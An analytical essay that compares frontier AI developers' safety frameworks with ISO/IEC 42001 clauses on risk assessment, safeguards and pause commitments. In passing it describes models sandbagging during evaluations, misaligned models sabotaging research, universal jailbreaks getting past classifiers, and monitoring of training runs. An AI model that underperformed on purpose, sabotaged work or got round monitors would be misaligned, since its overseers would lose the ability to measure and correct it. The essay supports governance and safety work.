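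Developers also disagree about what belongs on the list. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* assigns that risk instead to the company's rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas. Five months later, Google DeepMind announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) a new threshold for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with harm on a severe scale. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) included harmful manipulation in a separate document on its legal duties in California and the European Union.

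Developers keep the list short to focus on the most serious risks. Anthropic wants its policy to cover its most central measures against the catastrophic risks it prioritises, rather than grow to address every obligation. OpenAI sets a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it handles lesser harms through its other safety work. Their concern is sensible, since a committee with two hundred risks to review may spend most of its time on the familiar ones. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation instead identifies risks broadly and then decides under clause 6.1.2 which to treat first, so a minor risk gets less work but stays on the record.

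### How developers test a model

The frameworks are far more specific than the standard about testing. Control A.6.2.4 in Annex A covers measures for verifying and validating an AI system and criteria for using them, but it does not mention dangerous capabilities or how hard a tester should try to find them.

A capable model can look harmless if testers make too little effort. Capability elicitation means drawing out the most that a model can do, for example by giving it software tools, better instructions or extra training. Ziosi and colleagues report that Google does this so that its tests reflect the systems people are likely to build with the model.

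Anthropic's early methodology for this work included spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. In October 2024 the company replaced these figures with general requirements that testers match the effort expected of potential adversaries and informally estimate how further scaling and research would change the results. Anthropic explained that specific methods can become outdated and that the science of testing was too immature to support a precise buffer.

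Elicitation can also fail because the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If this happens, OpenAI plans to find a testing method that overcomes the problem or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's real ability. A developer with an ISO/IEC 42001 system would need a measure like these, because clause 6.1.2 requires a process that can produce valid results.

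Thorough elicitation is slow, so developers often run quicker tests first. Microsoft looks for early indicators of a dangerous capability and runs a deeper assessment if it finds them, according to Ziosi and colleagues. OpenAI uses tests that it can repeat for frequent releases, with periodic "deeper dives" to check that those tests still work. Flynn and colleagues describe early-warning tests as the core of Google DeepMind's approach. In April 2026, the company added lower "tracked" capability levels to spot less extreme risks sooner.

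A first result can lead to deeper tests, as it did with OpenAI's model Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a few days of internal tests and expert assessments led the company to conclude on August 6 that it could not rule out a critical capability. OpenAI then gathered more evidence and ran further tests before confirming that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

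Ziosi and colleagues found that general risk management standards rarely include this kind of trigger. Even ISO/IEC Guide 51, which gives detailed guidance on risk analysis, does not cover a preliminary search for warning signs. ISO/IEC 42001 allows developers to include early-warning tests and elicitation in their own process, but requires neither.

### From a test score to a level of risk

Clause 6.1.2 requires a level of risk, which a test score alone does not provide. Frameworks cover consequences well because they describe the catastrophe in advance. Likelihood is harder to estimate because a test usually covers only part of the path to harm.

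Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group must complete four steps to make a weapon and has a 20% chance of succeeding at each, whatever happens at the others. Its chance of completing all four is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. A test then shows that a model would raise the chance at one step to 80%.

| What the model does at the other three steps (invented) | Chance of completing all four | Increase |
|---|---|---|
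| Gives no help | 0.64% | 4 times |
| Helps just as much | About 41% | 256 times |

The test result is the same in both rows. To choose between them, the developer needs a threat model that covers all four steps, and then estimates of how many groups will try and how often its safeguards will stop them.

Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks omitted this step and did not make clear how the companies combined the results of several methods. Several companies mentioned threat modelling but rarely published their threat models, so outsiders could not tell how much work went into them.

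That criticism now needs some qualification. OpenAI's 2025 framework includes the step in principle, since it commits the company to assessing how likely severe harm is once a model is in use with its safeguards. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite requires a Risk Report to analyse the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, and then to give an overall assessment. This is close to what clause 6.1.2 requires. Neither Anthropic's policy nor ISO/IEC 42001 prescribes a method for getting from the tests to that assessment.

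Ordinary businesses have the same difficulty with much smaller risks. The AI Standards Hub reports that organisations find it hard to quantify the AI risks they have identified, and that many run pilots before a public release to see what goes wrong. A pilot can show how often a chatbot gives customers bad advice but not how often a model will contribute to a pandemic, so a frontier developer has to rely much more on threat models and expert judgement.

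### Comparing the result with the criteria

To evaluate risk, many frameworks compare a capability with a threshold instead of a risk with a criterion. Clause 6.1.2 also requires the developer to rank its risks for treatment. OpenAI does this in at least one case, putting biological tests ahead of chemical ones because biological threats could be more severe. But ranking a cyberattack against a pandemic would require a common scale, which the frameworks' tiers do not clearly provide.

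Frameworks can be more definite about what follows an assessment. Meta's links its thresholds to three outcomes: stop development, do not release, or release. Microsoft evaluates risk before and after it applies safeguards, as Guide 51 recommends, which helps a developer separate the choice of safeguards from the decision to release. ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar separation. The organization first compares risks with its criteria under clause 6.1.2, and a manager accepts the residual risk under clause 6.1.3.

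Ziosi and colleagues also found that companies rarely described what information they considered in this comparison or how they weighed it against a threshold. The companies may well keep these details in internal records. Clause 8.2 requires an organisation to keep the results of all its AI risk assessments, which would include results that were not alarming.

### Impact assessment

The impact assessment in clause 6.1.4 begins with the people a system could affect, whatever the developer's objectives are. The developer must then consider the results in its risk assessment.

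The guidance in Annex B of the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), an identical national edition of ISO/IEC 42001, covers people's legal position and life opportunities, their physical and psychological well-being, and human rights. It names children, elderly people, people with impairments and workers as groups that may need special protection.

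| Harm | Place in ISO/IEC 42001 | Place in Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair refusal of a loan | Annex B: fairness, access to financial services | Outside both |
| Psychological harm to a user | Annex B: well-being of individuals | Outside both |
| Exposure of personal data | Annex B: privacy | Outside both |
| Election misinformation | Annex B: effects on government | Outside both |
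| Loss of jobs | Annex B: employment opportunities | Outside both |
| Carbon emissions from computing | Annex B: environmental sustainability | Outside both |
| A biological attack with a model's help | Not named, but foreseeable misuse under clause 6.1.4 | Central to both |

One certified company's assessment looks much like the upper part of this table. The Cloud Security Alliance's *How to Assess and Treat AI Risks and Impacts with ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), an article by the audit firm Schellman, describes how StackAware, a small company, met the requirements. StackAware uses OpenAI's models but does not train its own. Its risk assessment found political bias and copyright infringement, among other problems. Its impact assessment considered scammers imitating officials' voices, data centres' water use, and whole occupations disappearing. A frontier developer has more reason than StackAware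 to examine such effects, because it supplies the models.

The topics in Annex B are guidance, and a developer may depart from them without giving a reason. But Clause 6.1.4 is a requirement, so an assessment limited to catastrophes would not meet it. A developer that already studies other harms, as Anthropic does through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, could bring that work into the management system instead of starting again.

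The framework's assessments would fit inside this wider assessment. A note to clause 6.1.4 allows an organisation to require specialised impact assessments, such as for safety or security, as part of its overall risk management. A developer could treat its work on catastrophic risk as a specialised safety assessment and carry out separate assessments for privacy, fairness and other harms.

Frameworks address misaligned behaviour more specifically than the clause does. A model that sabotages a company's research without being asked to is neither an intended use nor misuse by a person. The clause is broad enough to include such sabotage, because it also covers deployment and the consequences of developing AI systems, but a developer following the text alone might overlook it. Anthropic names this threat in its policy and requires its Risk Reports to address it. Google DeepMind previously applied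 its reviews only to external launches, but now also reviews large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for advanced AI research.

Neither kind of document deals easily with general-purpose models. Clause 6.1.4 requires the assessment to consider the specific technical and social setting in which the organisation deploys the system, but a frontier model may run in thousands of products. *Open Problems* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes ISO/IEC 42001 as one of several standards that mainly address narrow AI. It adds that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. The 2025 memo suggests that developers learn about outside uses through contracts and monitoring after release. The setting is much clearer for internal use, which the developer can observe directly.

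### When a new assessment is due

Clauses 8.2 and 8.4 require the developer to repeat its risk and impact assessments "at planned intervals or when significant changes" arise. Neither clause sets a maximum interval, and the standard does not define a significant change. Because of the word "or", a company could argue that a yearly assessment is enough, though a cautious developer would reassess in both cases.

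Annex B gives examples of changes that could call for a new impact assessment. They concern the system's purpose and context, the complexity of its technology, its level of automation, and the sensitivity of its data. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives separate guidance on impact assessments. A summary by the law firm CMS, *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, gives changes in use, data or legal context as examples. None of these examples directly describes the change that matters most in a frontier framework, a large increase in a new model's capabilities with no change in its stated purpose.

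Anthropic once had a numerical trigger for this. From October 2024, it called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months of improvements made after a model's main training. Effective compute combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling both is a fourfold rise. The time limit had been three months, but Anthropic found that this pushed teams to test often at the expense of thoroughness.

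Unlike a fixed interval, a trigger based on effective compute adjusts to the pace of progress, as Anthropic's example of normal and doubled progress illustrates.

| Pace of progress | Time to a fourfold rise | Rise during a fixed six months |
|---|---|---|
| Ninefold in a year | 7.6 months | 3 times |
| 81-fold in a year | 3.8 months | 9 times |

Anthropic's current rules rely less on numbers. Its Risk Reports, due every three to six months, must describe its models and activities as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a "significantly more capable" model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. "Significantly" leaves about as much to judgement as "significant" does in the standard, although Anthropic at least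 specifies that the change must be in capability or risk.

OpenAI tests each model for the tracked capabilities during development and before deployment. It also reviews its list of tracked risks periodically or when it learns significant new information. An annual assessment could satisfy the "planned intervals" in clause 8.2, so these schedules are more demanding than the standard's minimum.

The standard can be stricter about when an assessment is due. Both clauses apply when someone proposes a significant change, so a developer should assess a much more capable internal model before staff start using it. Anthropic's 30-day period begins only when the company determines that a model already in internal use could pose the greater risk. That deadline is for publication, so the company may have assessed the model earlier, and an internal record made before deployment could satisfy the clauses.

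Clause 8.2 requires a new risk assessment when a significant change is proposed or has already occurred, but clause 8.4, which covers impact assessments, mentions only proposed changes. If users discovered a new way to make a released model far more capable, the developer would have to redo the risk assessment, but clause 8.4, read literally, would let the impact assessment wait until the next planned date. A developer could close this gap by using the same triggers for both assessments.

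## Do required safeguards work as risk treatment?

Once a developer knows which risks matter most, clause 6.1.3 requires a process for deciding what to do about them, and clause 8.3 requires the developer to carry out that decision and check the results. A frontier safety framework usually makes part of the decision earlier, by stating what safeguards a model will need if it crosses a capability threshold.

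### The steps in clause 6.1.3

The developer starts by choosing a treatment option for each risk. The clause doesn't name the options, but StackAware, the small certified company described in the Cloud Security Alliance article, used the traditional four: accept, avoid, transfer and mitigate. It accepted the risk that OpenAI might leak data between customers, because it lacked the leverage to negotiate a separate system. It transferred some of its copyright risk to OpenAI, which had agreed to cover certain legal claims. A frontier developer can't treat the risk of a pandemic by transferring it, because a contract that shifts legal costs doesn't prevent deaths.

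After choosing its options, the developer must:

1. determine every control it needs to carry them out
2. compare those controls with Annex A, to check that it has missed nothing necessary
3. add any necessary controls that Annex A lacks
4. consider the guidance in Annex B on implementation
5. write the statement of applicability, with reasons for including or excluding controls
6. write a treatment plan
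7. have the designated managers approve the plan and accept the residual risk.

The clause does not specify what goes in the treatment plan. Ziosi and colleagues explain that in general risk management standards, the plan sets out how the organisation will implement its chosen options. The statement of applicability is closer to an inventory. According to a note in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC 42001, it should reflect every identified risk and the controls for it, so a developer could arrange it risk by risk. The developer must tell its staff about the necessary controls but only has to make them available to interested parties "as appropriate", so it could withhold details that would help an attacker.

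Clause 8.3 requires the developer to carry out its risk treatment plan and verify that it works. If a treatment does not work, the developer must review it, repeat the risk treatment process in clause 6.1.3 and update the plan. It must also treat any new risks found in later assessments.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections as a treatment plan

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Each level is a set of safeguards of a certain strength. In its report on the activation, Anthropic divides the ASL-3 protections into deployment safeguards and security measures. The deployment safeguards mainly guard against universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to answer most questions in a dangerous field despite its safeguards. The security measures protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from attackers who don't work for a state.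 Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without any safeguards.

The main deployment safeguard is a set of classifiers, AI models that check users' requests and the main model's answers. Anthropic uses some classifiers to block dangerous exchanges in real time and more powerful ones to look for jailbreaks afterwards. Its 2024 plans described classifiers that would update their score as the main model wrote, so that they could intervene before an answer was finished. The plans also described a model that needs little compute, which would scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger model.

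Suppose a developer entered these protections in its treatment plan for the risk that a model helps someone make a known type of biological weapon. For each protection, the table shows the closest control in Annex A and what the developer would have to add.

| ASL-3 protection | Nearest Annex A control | What the developer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time classifiers | A.6.2.6: monitoring in operation | The classifiers and the rules on what they block |
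| Later checks for jailbreaks | A.6.2.8: event logs | A search of the records for misuse |
| Access controls for trusted users | None specific | Vetting of users and rules for exemptions |
| Red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards | A.6.2.4: verification and validation | Testers who think like attackers |
| Bug bounties | A.8.3: outside reports of adverse impacts | An invitation to attack the system, and payment |
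| Threat intelligence | None specific | Research into what attackers are trying |
| Security of model weights | None specific | Controls from an ISO/IEC 27001 system, and limits on outgoing data |

A developer comparing its plan with Annex A would find controls for monitoring its model, keeping logs, testing and accepting reports from outsiders, but none for blocking questions about pathogens or vetting biologists who need an exemption. Under control A.9.4, an organisation ensures that people use an AI system as intended. The control's objective is the organisation's own responsible use of AI, so it fits a bank using a chatbot better than a developer with millions of customers.

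Every line of the table therefore has the grade "room for it". StackAware did something similar on a small scale when it applied all the Annex A controls and also invited ethical hackers to report flaws in its systems. In its statement of applicability, a developer could briefly justify including the classifiers by saying that its risk assessment found the unprotected model would give novices significant help. But a developer could apply all 38 Annex A controls without any such classifier if its risk assessment found none necessary or its managers accepted the residual risk.

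### Model weights and ISO/IEC 27001

The guidance in Annex B mentions model stealing as a security threat twice, once for system design and once for operation. It advises organisations to consider or identify such threats, but no control in Annex A specifically covers protecting model weights.

Annex D points to ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. An organisation that wants to handle security as thoroughly as it handles AI can run an information security management system alongside its AI management system and combine overlapping controls. Information security means preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability. Theft of model weights is a loss of confidentiality, and secret changes to them are a loss of integrity, so both risks belong in an ISO/IEC 27001 system.

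Much of the ASL-3 security work would fit there easily. Anthropic uses more than 100 security controls and describes many of them as best practices that other security-conscious organisations already follow. For example, two people must authorise access to model weights, and staff computers run only approved software. Anthropic also planned to place fake model weights in its systems to help detect intruders.

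Limits on outgoing data are more specific to AI. Anthropic restricts the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold its weights, which makes a large file slow to steal. In a hypothetical case, a thief copying one terabyte of weights at a limit of 10 megabits per second would need more than nine days, and the security team might notice in that time. A developer could record this limit as an additional control in its ISO/IEC 27001 system and refer to it in its ISO/IEC 42001 statement of applicability, instead of keeping two sets of records.

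The treatment plan would also have to record the threats that the safeguards do not cover. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state, from the threats covered by the ASL-3 security standard. It reasoned that the weapons threat involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. It therefore concluded that the few employees who could steal the weights made little difference to the risk. This explanation would be suitable for an ISO/IEC 42001 system, where theft by such insiders would be a residual risk for a manager to accept.

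### Choosing safeguards before or after the assessment

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that twelve companies' frameworks share, including capability thresholds that call for new safeguards. Before a model exists, a developer using such a threshold decides what safeguards the model will need. Under clause 6.1.3 of ISO/IEC 42001, the developer chooses controls in light of its risk assessment, so two models past the same threshold could receive different safeguards.

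A developer can adopt its framework's list of required safeguards as a minimum, then use each new risk assessment to find out whether the model needs more. It cannot treat the list as complete in advance, because clause 6.1.3 requires the developer to determine all the controls necessary for the risks it has found.

Ziosi and colleagues found in their October 2025 memo that Anthropic and Meta tied defined sets of safeguards to particular levels. The frameworks they studied included many measures that AI risk management standards seldom mention, such as misuse filters and staged releases, which give the outside world time to prepare. But the companies rarely explained how they would implement these measures, although they may have done so internally. OpenAI was a rare exception and had an explicit plan for choosing safeguards and determining whether they were sufficient. Meta assessed the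 residual risk before deciding on deployment, and Microsoft considered whether a model's benefits outweighed that risk.

The memo also draws on ISO/IEC Guide 51, which ranks safety measures: first a safer design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. For a language model, this might mean first keeping dangerous material out of the training data, then using classifiers, and only then relying on warnings to customers. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no such order, so a developer could go straight to classifiers without considering whether it could build a model with less knowledge of weapons.

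Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards require developers to justify their safeguards, report how well they work and address residual risk. Anthropic's policy has since moved in this direction by requiring each Risk Report to describe the safeguards in place, discuss their effectiveness and explain why the benefits justify the remaining risks. Anthropic also promises to keep its practices in line with that description or to track and report noteworthy changes. In an ISO/IEC 42001 system, the report could supply much of the content for the statement of applicability and the treatment plan.

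### From lists of safeguards to strong arguments

Anthropic moved away from fixed lists of safeguards in two steps. In October 2024 it stopped detailing specific safeguards for ASL-3 and instead set the standard of protection they had to achieve, so that it could change its methods as it learned more. GovAI notes that the February 2026 rewrite specifies safeguards only for the next level beyond current capabilities, whereas earlier versions specified them for two levels. Anthropic says it found lists of controls for future levels "overly rigid" and now prefers to focus on the argument a developer should make about its risks.

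In the rewrite, Anthropic also separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. For each threshold, it recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument for a particular conclusion.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Conclusion a developer should argue for |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
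| Novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2) | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses; give policymakers proposals for early detection and response | The same for well-funded attackers |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, how the company monitors them, and the overall risk | AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
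| Automated AI research | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test models' alignment and improve internal red-teaming | Neither users backed by powerful states nor insiders with full access will gain significant help in causing a catastrophe, and the models are unlikely to cause one on their own |

This is much closer to clause 6.1.3, because the developer chooses safeguards that suit the risk and then defends its choice. But the strong argument must show more than the clause requires. Anthropic's recommendation is about the combined result of the controls, and a developer could justify every entry in its statement of applicability without showing that the controls are enough together.

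Only Anthropic's own plan could go straight into a treatment plan, because the company does not promise to follow its recommendations unilaterally. Comparing its plan with its recommendations can reveal residual risk. For CB-2, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. GovAI describes that level as protection against theft by state-level adversaries, whereas ASL-3 security is aimed mainly at other attackers. If Anthropic did only what its plan requires, some risk of theft by a state would remain, and a manager would have to accept it under clause 6.1.3.

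The plan for misaligned AI consists mostly of reporting. A promise to describe the company's monitoring does not itself change the risk, so the developer would have to include the monitoring in a treatment plan.

### When safeguards are good enough

ISO/IEC 42001 has no test for whether safeguards are sufficient and leaves that judgement to the developer. The frameworks give more guidance on making it, but they also leave much of it open.

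Google DeepMind follows almost the same sequence as the standard. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company assesses the risk from a model without safeguards, applies safeguards, assesses the residual risk and then decides whether that risk is acceptable. For models that reach its critical capability levels, it uses a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. If the danger is misuse, the company considers:

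- how well the safeguards work
- how widely it plans to release the model
- how often similar harm has happened, and how severe it was
- what other public models can do, and what safeguards they have.

It can also accept its security as adequate if the protection matches what others apply to models with similar capabilities.

These considerations are sensible, but the framework doesn't define the "acceptable level" to which safeguards must reduce risk before deployment. A company using it inside an ISO/IEC 42001 system would still have to write risk criteria. The comparison with other models also sets a moving baseline, so weaker safeguards can pass if competitors protect their models badly. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the new version, judged it an improvement overall but found that it still relied on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

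OpenAI requires its safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says version 2 has stronger requirements for what this means in practice. The Decoder reports that the Safety Advisory Group evaluates whether safeguards are sufficient and that management makes the final decision, which it can revisit if new data appears. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about that version, argues that it is weak on the level of assurance and so doesn't commit OpenAI to much. The post also says OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

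By August 2026 OpenAI had put more specific safeguards in place. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as its model Sol. OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model added about 20% to the computing needed to run it. It also required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. An auditor could check fairly easily whether OpenAI followed the monitoring rule, but could not as easily judge whether the evidence of alignment was strong enough. OpenAI intends to bring these safeguards together in its revised framework.

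### Checking that safeguards still work

To verify a safeguard under clause 8.3, a developer has to decide in advance what result the safeguard should produce. The developer cannot show that nobody will ever defeat it, because no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

That choice can make the check easier or harder to pass. Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first classifiers stopped 95% of the attacks known in 2025. A later version might stop 95% of those attacks but only 80% of the new attacks of 2026. It would match the original on the old test, but the share of current attacks getting through would have risen from 5% to 20%. To keep the risk steady, a developer would have to update the test attacks as well as the classifiers.

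Anthropic uses red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence to keep looking for new jailbreaks. It also aims for its internal testers to become better at finding them than all its bug bounty participants combined. Under its 2024 plans, staff would respond to a new jailbreak by patching the weakness and retraining the classifiers. If they couldn't patch it immediately, they would adjust the model's instructions in the meantime. Clause 8.3 requires this kind of response when a treatment fails, but it sets no deadline.

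### Fixed or flexible lists

Developers have practical reasons to avoid fixed lists of safeguards. Google DeepMind says it can't always anticipate which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier, so it may choose them only when a model reaches a threshold. Some safeguards may not be feasible yet. GovAI reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, emphasised how much work the ASL-3 protections had taken and claimed that RAND's Security Level 5 was not currently possible. Fixed lists can also distort the assessment, because a company has a reason not to declare that its model has crossed a threshold if crossing it automatically brings very costly safeguards.

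Flexible lists also give a company a reason to decide, after it has built a valuable model, that cheap safeguards are enough. A published list makes this harder, because outsiders can see when the company changes it. Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders, for example, appeared in its policy's changelog. Under ISO/IEC 42001, managers could have approved the same choice in an internal treatment plan without telling the public.

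A list of required safeguards also gives staff time to prepare. A company can retrain a classifier fairly quickly, but rebuilding its security to withstand attacks by a state could take much longer, so starting when a model crosses the threshold may be too late. GovAI notes that Anthropic's rewrite weakened its commitments on future security. Anthropic had never clearly defined its ASL-4 standards, which makes the loss smaller, but it had at least committed to meeting a higher standard.

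A fixed list therefore makes most sense for safeguards that take a long time to build, especially the security of model weights. Developers need more flexibility with classifiers and other defences that must change as attackers change their methods. Google DeepMind already divides its safeguards roughly this way. It recommends security levels for its thresholds and has a process for choosing and reviewing deployment safeguards. In an ISO/IEC 42001 system, a developer could write the security levels into its own requirements, so that missing one would be a nonconformity. It could then choose the other safeguards through clause 6.1.3 after each assessment.

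## Does any clause correspond to a commitment to pause?

Under a pause condition, a developer commits in advance to stop or wait if it finds that its safeguards are too weak for a model and that it can't strengthen them quickly. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such requirement, but several of its provisions come close.

### The nearest clauses

Under the standard, a risk that is unacceptable by the criteria in clause 6.1.1 leads only to treatment. Nothing in clauses 6.1.2 and 6.1.3 forbids the organisation to keep training or selling the model in the meantime.

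Stopping is one possible risk treatment, because an organisation can avoid a risk by not starting or continuing the activity that causes it. A developer could therefore include a six-month delay in its treatment plan. It could also include a better classifier, or accept the risk, because clause 6.1.3 does not rank the options.

The standard requires only a manager's approval in cases where a pause condition would make the company stop. In the invented example above, the developer's criterion allowed a model to add up to 0.01 successful attacks a year, and the weaker safeguards left 0.015. A manager could still accept that risk under clause 6.1.3, perhaps because a better classifier was due in the spring, and the model could go on sale. If managers did this routinely, an auditor might well object that the criterion no longer separated acceptable from unacceptable risks, but the company could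 respond by raising the criterion.

This arrangement works for most organisations that use the standard. A bank shouldn't have to switch off a chatbot that sometimes gives the wrong opening hours, and a manager who has signed for a risk can't easily deny knowing about it. The arrangement works much less well for catastrophic risks, because most of the people who would be harmed are outside the company, while the managers who accept the risk may gain from the release.

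Clause 8.1 requires the organisation to set criteria for its operational processes and to control the processes accordingly. The organisation must also control planned changes, review the consequences of unintended changes and reduce any adverse effects as necessary. If a model in training turned out to be far better at hacking than its developer had planned, the developer would have to respond. It could suspend training, but tighter monitoring might also satisfy the clause.

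The deployment control in Annex A, A.6.2.5, comes closest to a pause condition. An organisation that adopts it writes a deployment plan and ensures that a system meets appropriate requirements before deployment. Annex B calls these requirements release criteria and gives examples, such as tests the system must pass and approvals from management. A model that fails its release criteria can't be deployed until it meets them. But the organisation chooses the criteria and could make them lenient. The control also doesn't cover training. For training, a developer could use control A.6.1.3, on processes for responsible design and development, since its guidance suggests approvals at various stages.

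Clause 10.2 requires an organisation to correct a nonconformity and deal with the consequences, which could mean withdrawing a model. But a very dangerous model is not in itself a nonconformity. If the developer followed its own process and a manager accepted the residual risk, clause 10.2 does not require the developer to stop.

A pause condition therefore gets the grade "room for it". It would fit best in the criteria under clause 8.1 and the release criteria under A.6.2.5.

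### A condition that an auditor could check

The standard becomes much stricter if a developer writes a pause condition into its own management system. Ignoring it is then a nonconformity, even if every senior manager favoured the release. Such a condition might read as follows, with an invented figure of 95%:

> The company will not offer a model that exceeds the CB-1 threshold to the general public while its misuse classifiers stop fewer than 95% of the attacks in the current test set. No manager may accept a shortfall as residual risk. Release may begin only after the head of safeguards has signed a test report that is less than 30 days old and shows the required result.

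The ban on accepting a shortfall is essential because without it, a manager could approve the remaining risk under clause 6.1.3 and argue that this settled the matter.

An auditor would ask for:

- the wording in force on the day of release, its approval and any earlier versions
- the CB-1 test results for every model, including unreleased ones
- the signed report, the raw results behind it and a history of changes to the test set
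- server logs showing when the public first had access
- any requests to release a model early, and the replies
- a list of customers with special access, to check that the company hasn't called a general release something else.

Some of these checks need no expertise in biology. If public access began on March 3 and the head of safeguards signed the report on March 5, the auditor can record a nonconformity regardless of how the classifiers scored. Judging whether the test attacks were realistic is much harder, and a company could meet the 95% figure by keeping old attacks in the test set.

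This condition also covers only public release. A condition for starting a training run would have to rely on other evidence, because the model wouldn't exist yet. The developer could require a forecast of the model's abilities and a certain level of security for the computers that will hold the weights.

A management system does little to strengthen a vague promise. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". An auditor could not test this promise, because it doesn't specify whose belief counts or what evidence would change it. The company could remove even a precise condition before it applied, so it also matters who may change the framework.

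### How Anthropic's commitment changed

Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, implicitly committed the company to pause, because it had to stop scaling up its models if the safeguards for the next level of capability weren't ready. The October 2024 version loosened many details but, according to its changelog, kept the "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

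The February 2026 rewrite removed that commitment. Anthropic says the earlier policy promised to reduce the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels whether or not other developers did the same. It dropped the promise because of what it calls a collective action problem, in which a careful company that pauses alone lets careless ones set the pace. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

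Given that concession, critics can reasonably object that Anthropic gave up a firm commitment because of a conflict it expected, when it could have kept the commitment until the conflict came. Anthropic would probably answer that rewriting a safety policy in the middle of a race, with a finished model waiting, would look worse and might be done badly.

In a June 2026 post, Anthropic wrote that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that a company continuing while others paused could take the lead, as Quartz (2026) reported. In the same post, it argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That week, OpenAI argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that no single lab should decide the pace.

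A reader's comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) uses rough numbers to illustrate the case against stopping alone. A careful company might think there is an 80% chance that things go well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. If the company stops and the rival carries on, the chance falls by 20 percentage points.

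The calculation changes if one company's pause might lead others to pause. Suppose, to invent another figure, that the chance of a good outcome is 95% if everyone pauses. If the others follow with probability *q*, stopping gives a chance of 0.95*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*), which exceeds 0.8 once *q* is above about 57%. So the disagreement is partly about how much influence one company has over the rest, and partly about how much safer a general pause would make the world.

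Critics dispute both of these inputs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that by racing to superintelligence, Anthropic induces others to race as well. If he is right, Anthropic can't treat its rivals' speed as fixed, because its own choices partly determine it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. He therefore favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to signal seriousness to China before negotiating an international deal. If the negotiations failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, so his plan also depends on competitors.

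Anthropic prefers regulation that binds everyone. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei wants to slow development by blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This resembles the rule Anthropic dropped for itself in February, but a regulator would enforce it, and it would also apply to rivals.

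### Conditions that depend on competitors

Appendix A of version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy still contains firm promises to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research, and depend on what competitors are doing.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
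| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay as needed until its own protection against risk is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

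The promise in the first row can expire before the safeguards are ready. Suppose Anthropic has a nine-month lead and needs eight months to secure its model. It would have to wait, but if a rival unexpectedly caught up after four months, the duty to delay would end four months before the safeguards were ready.

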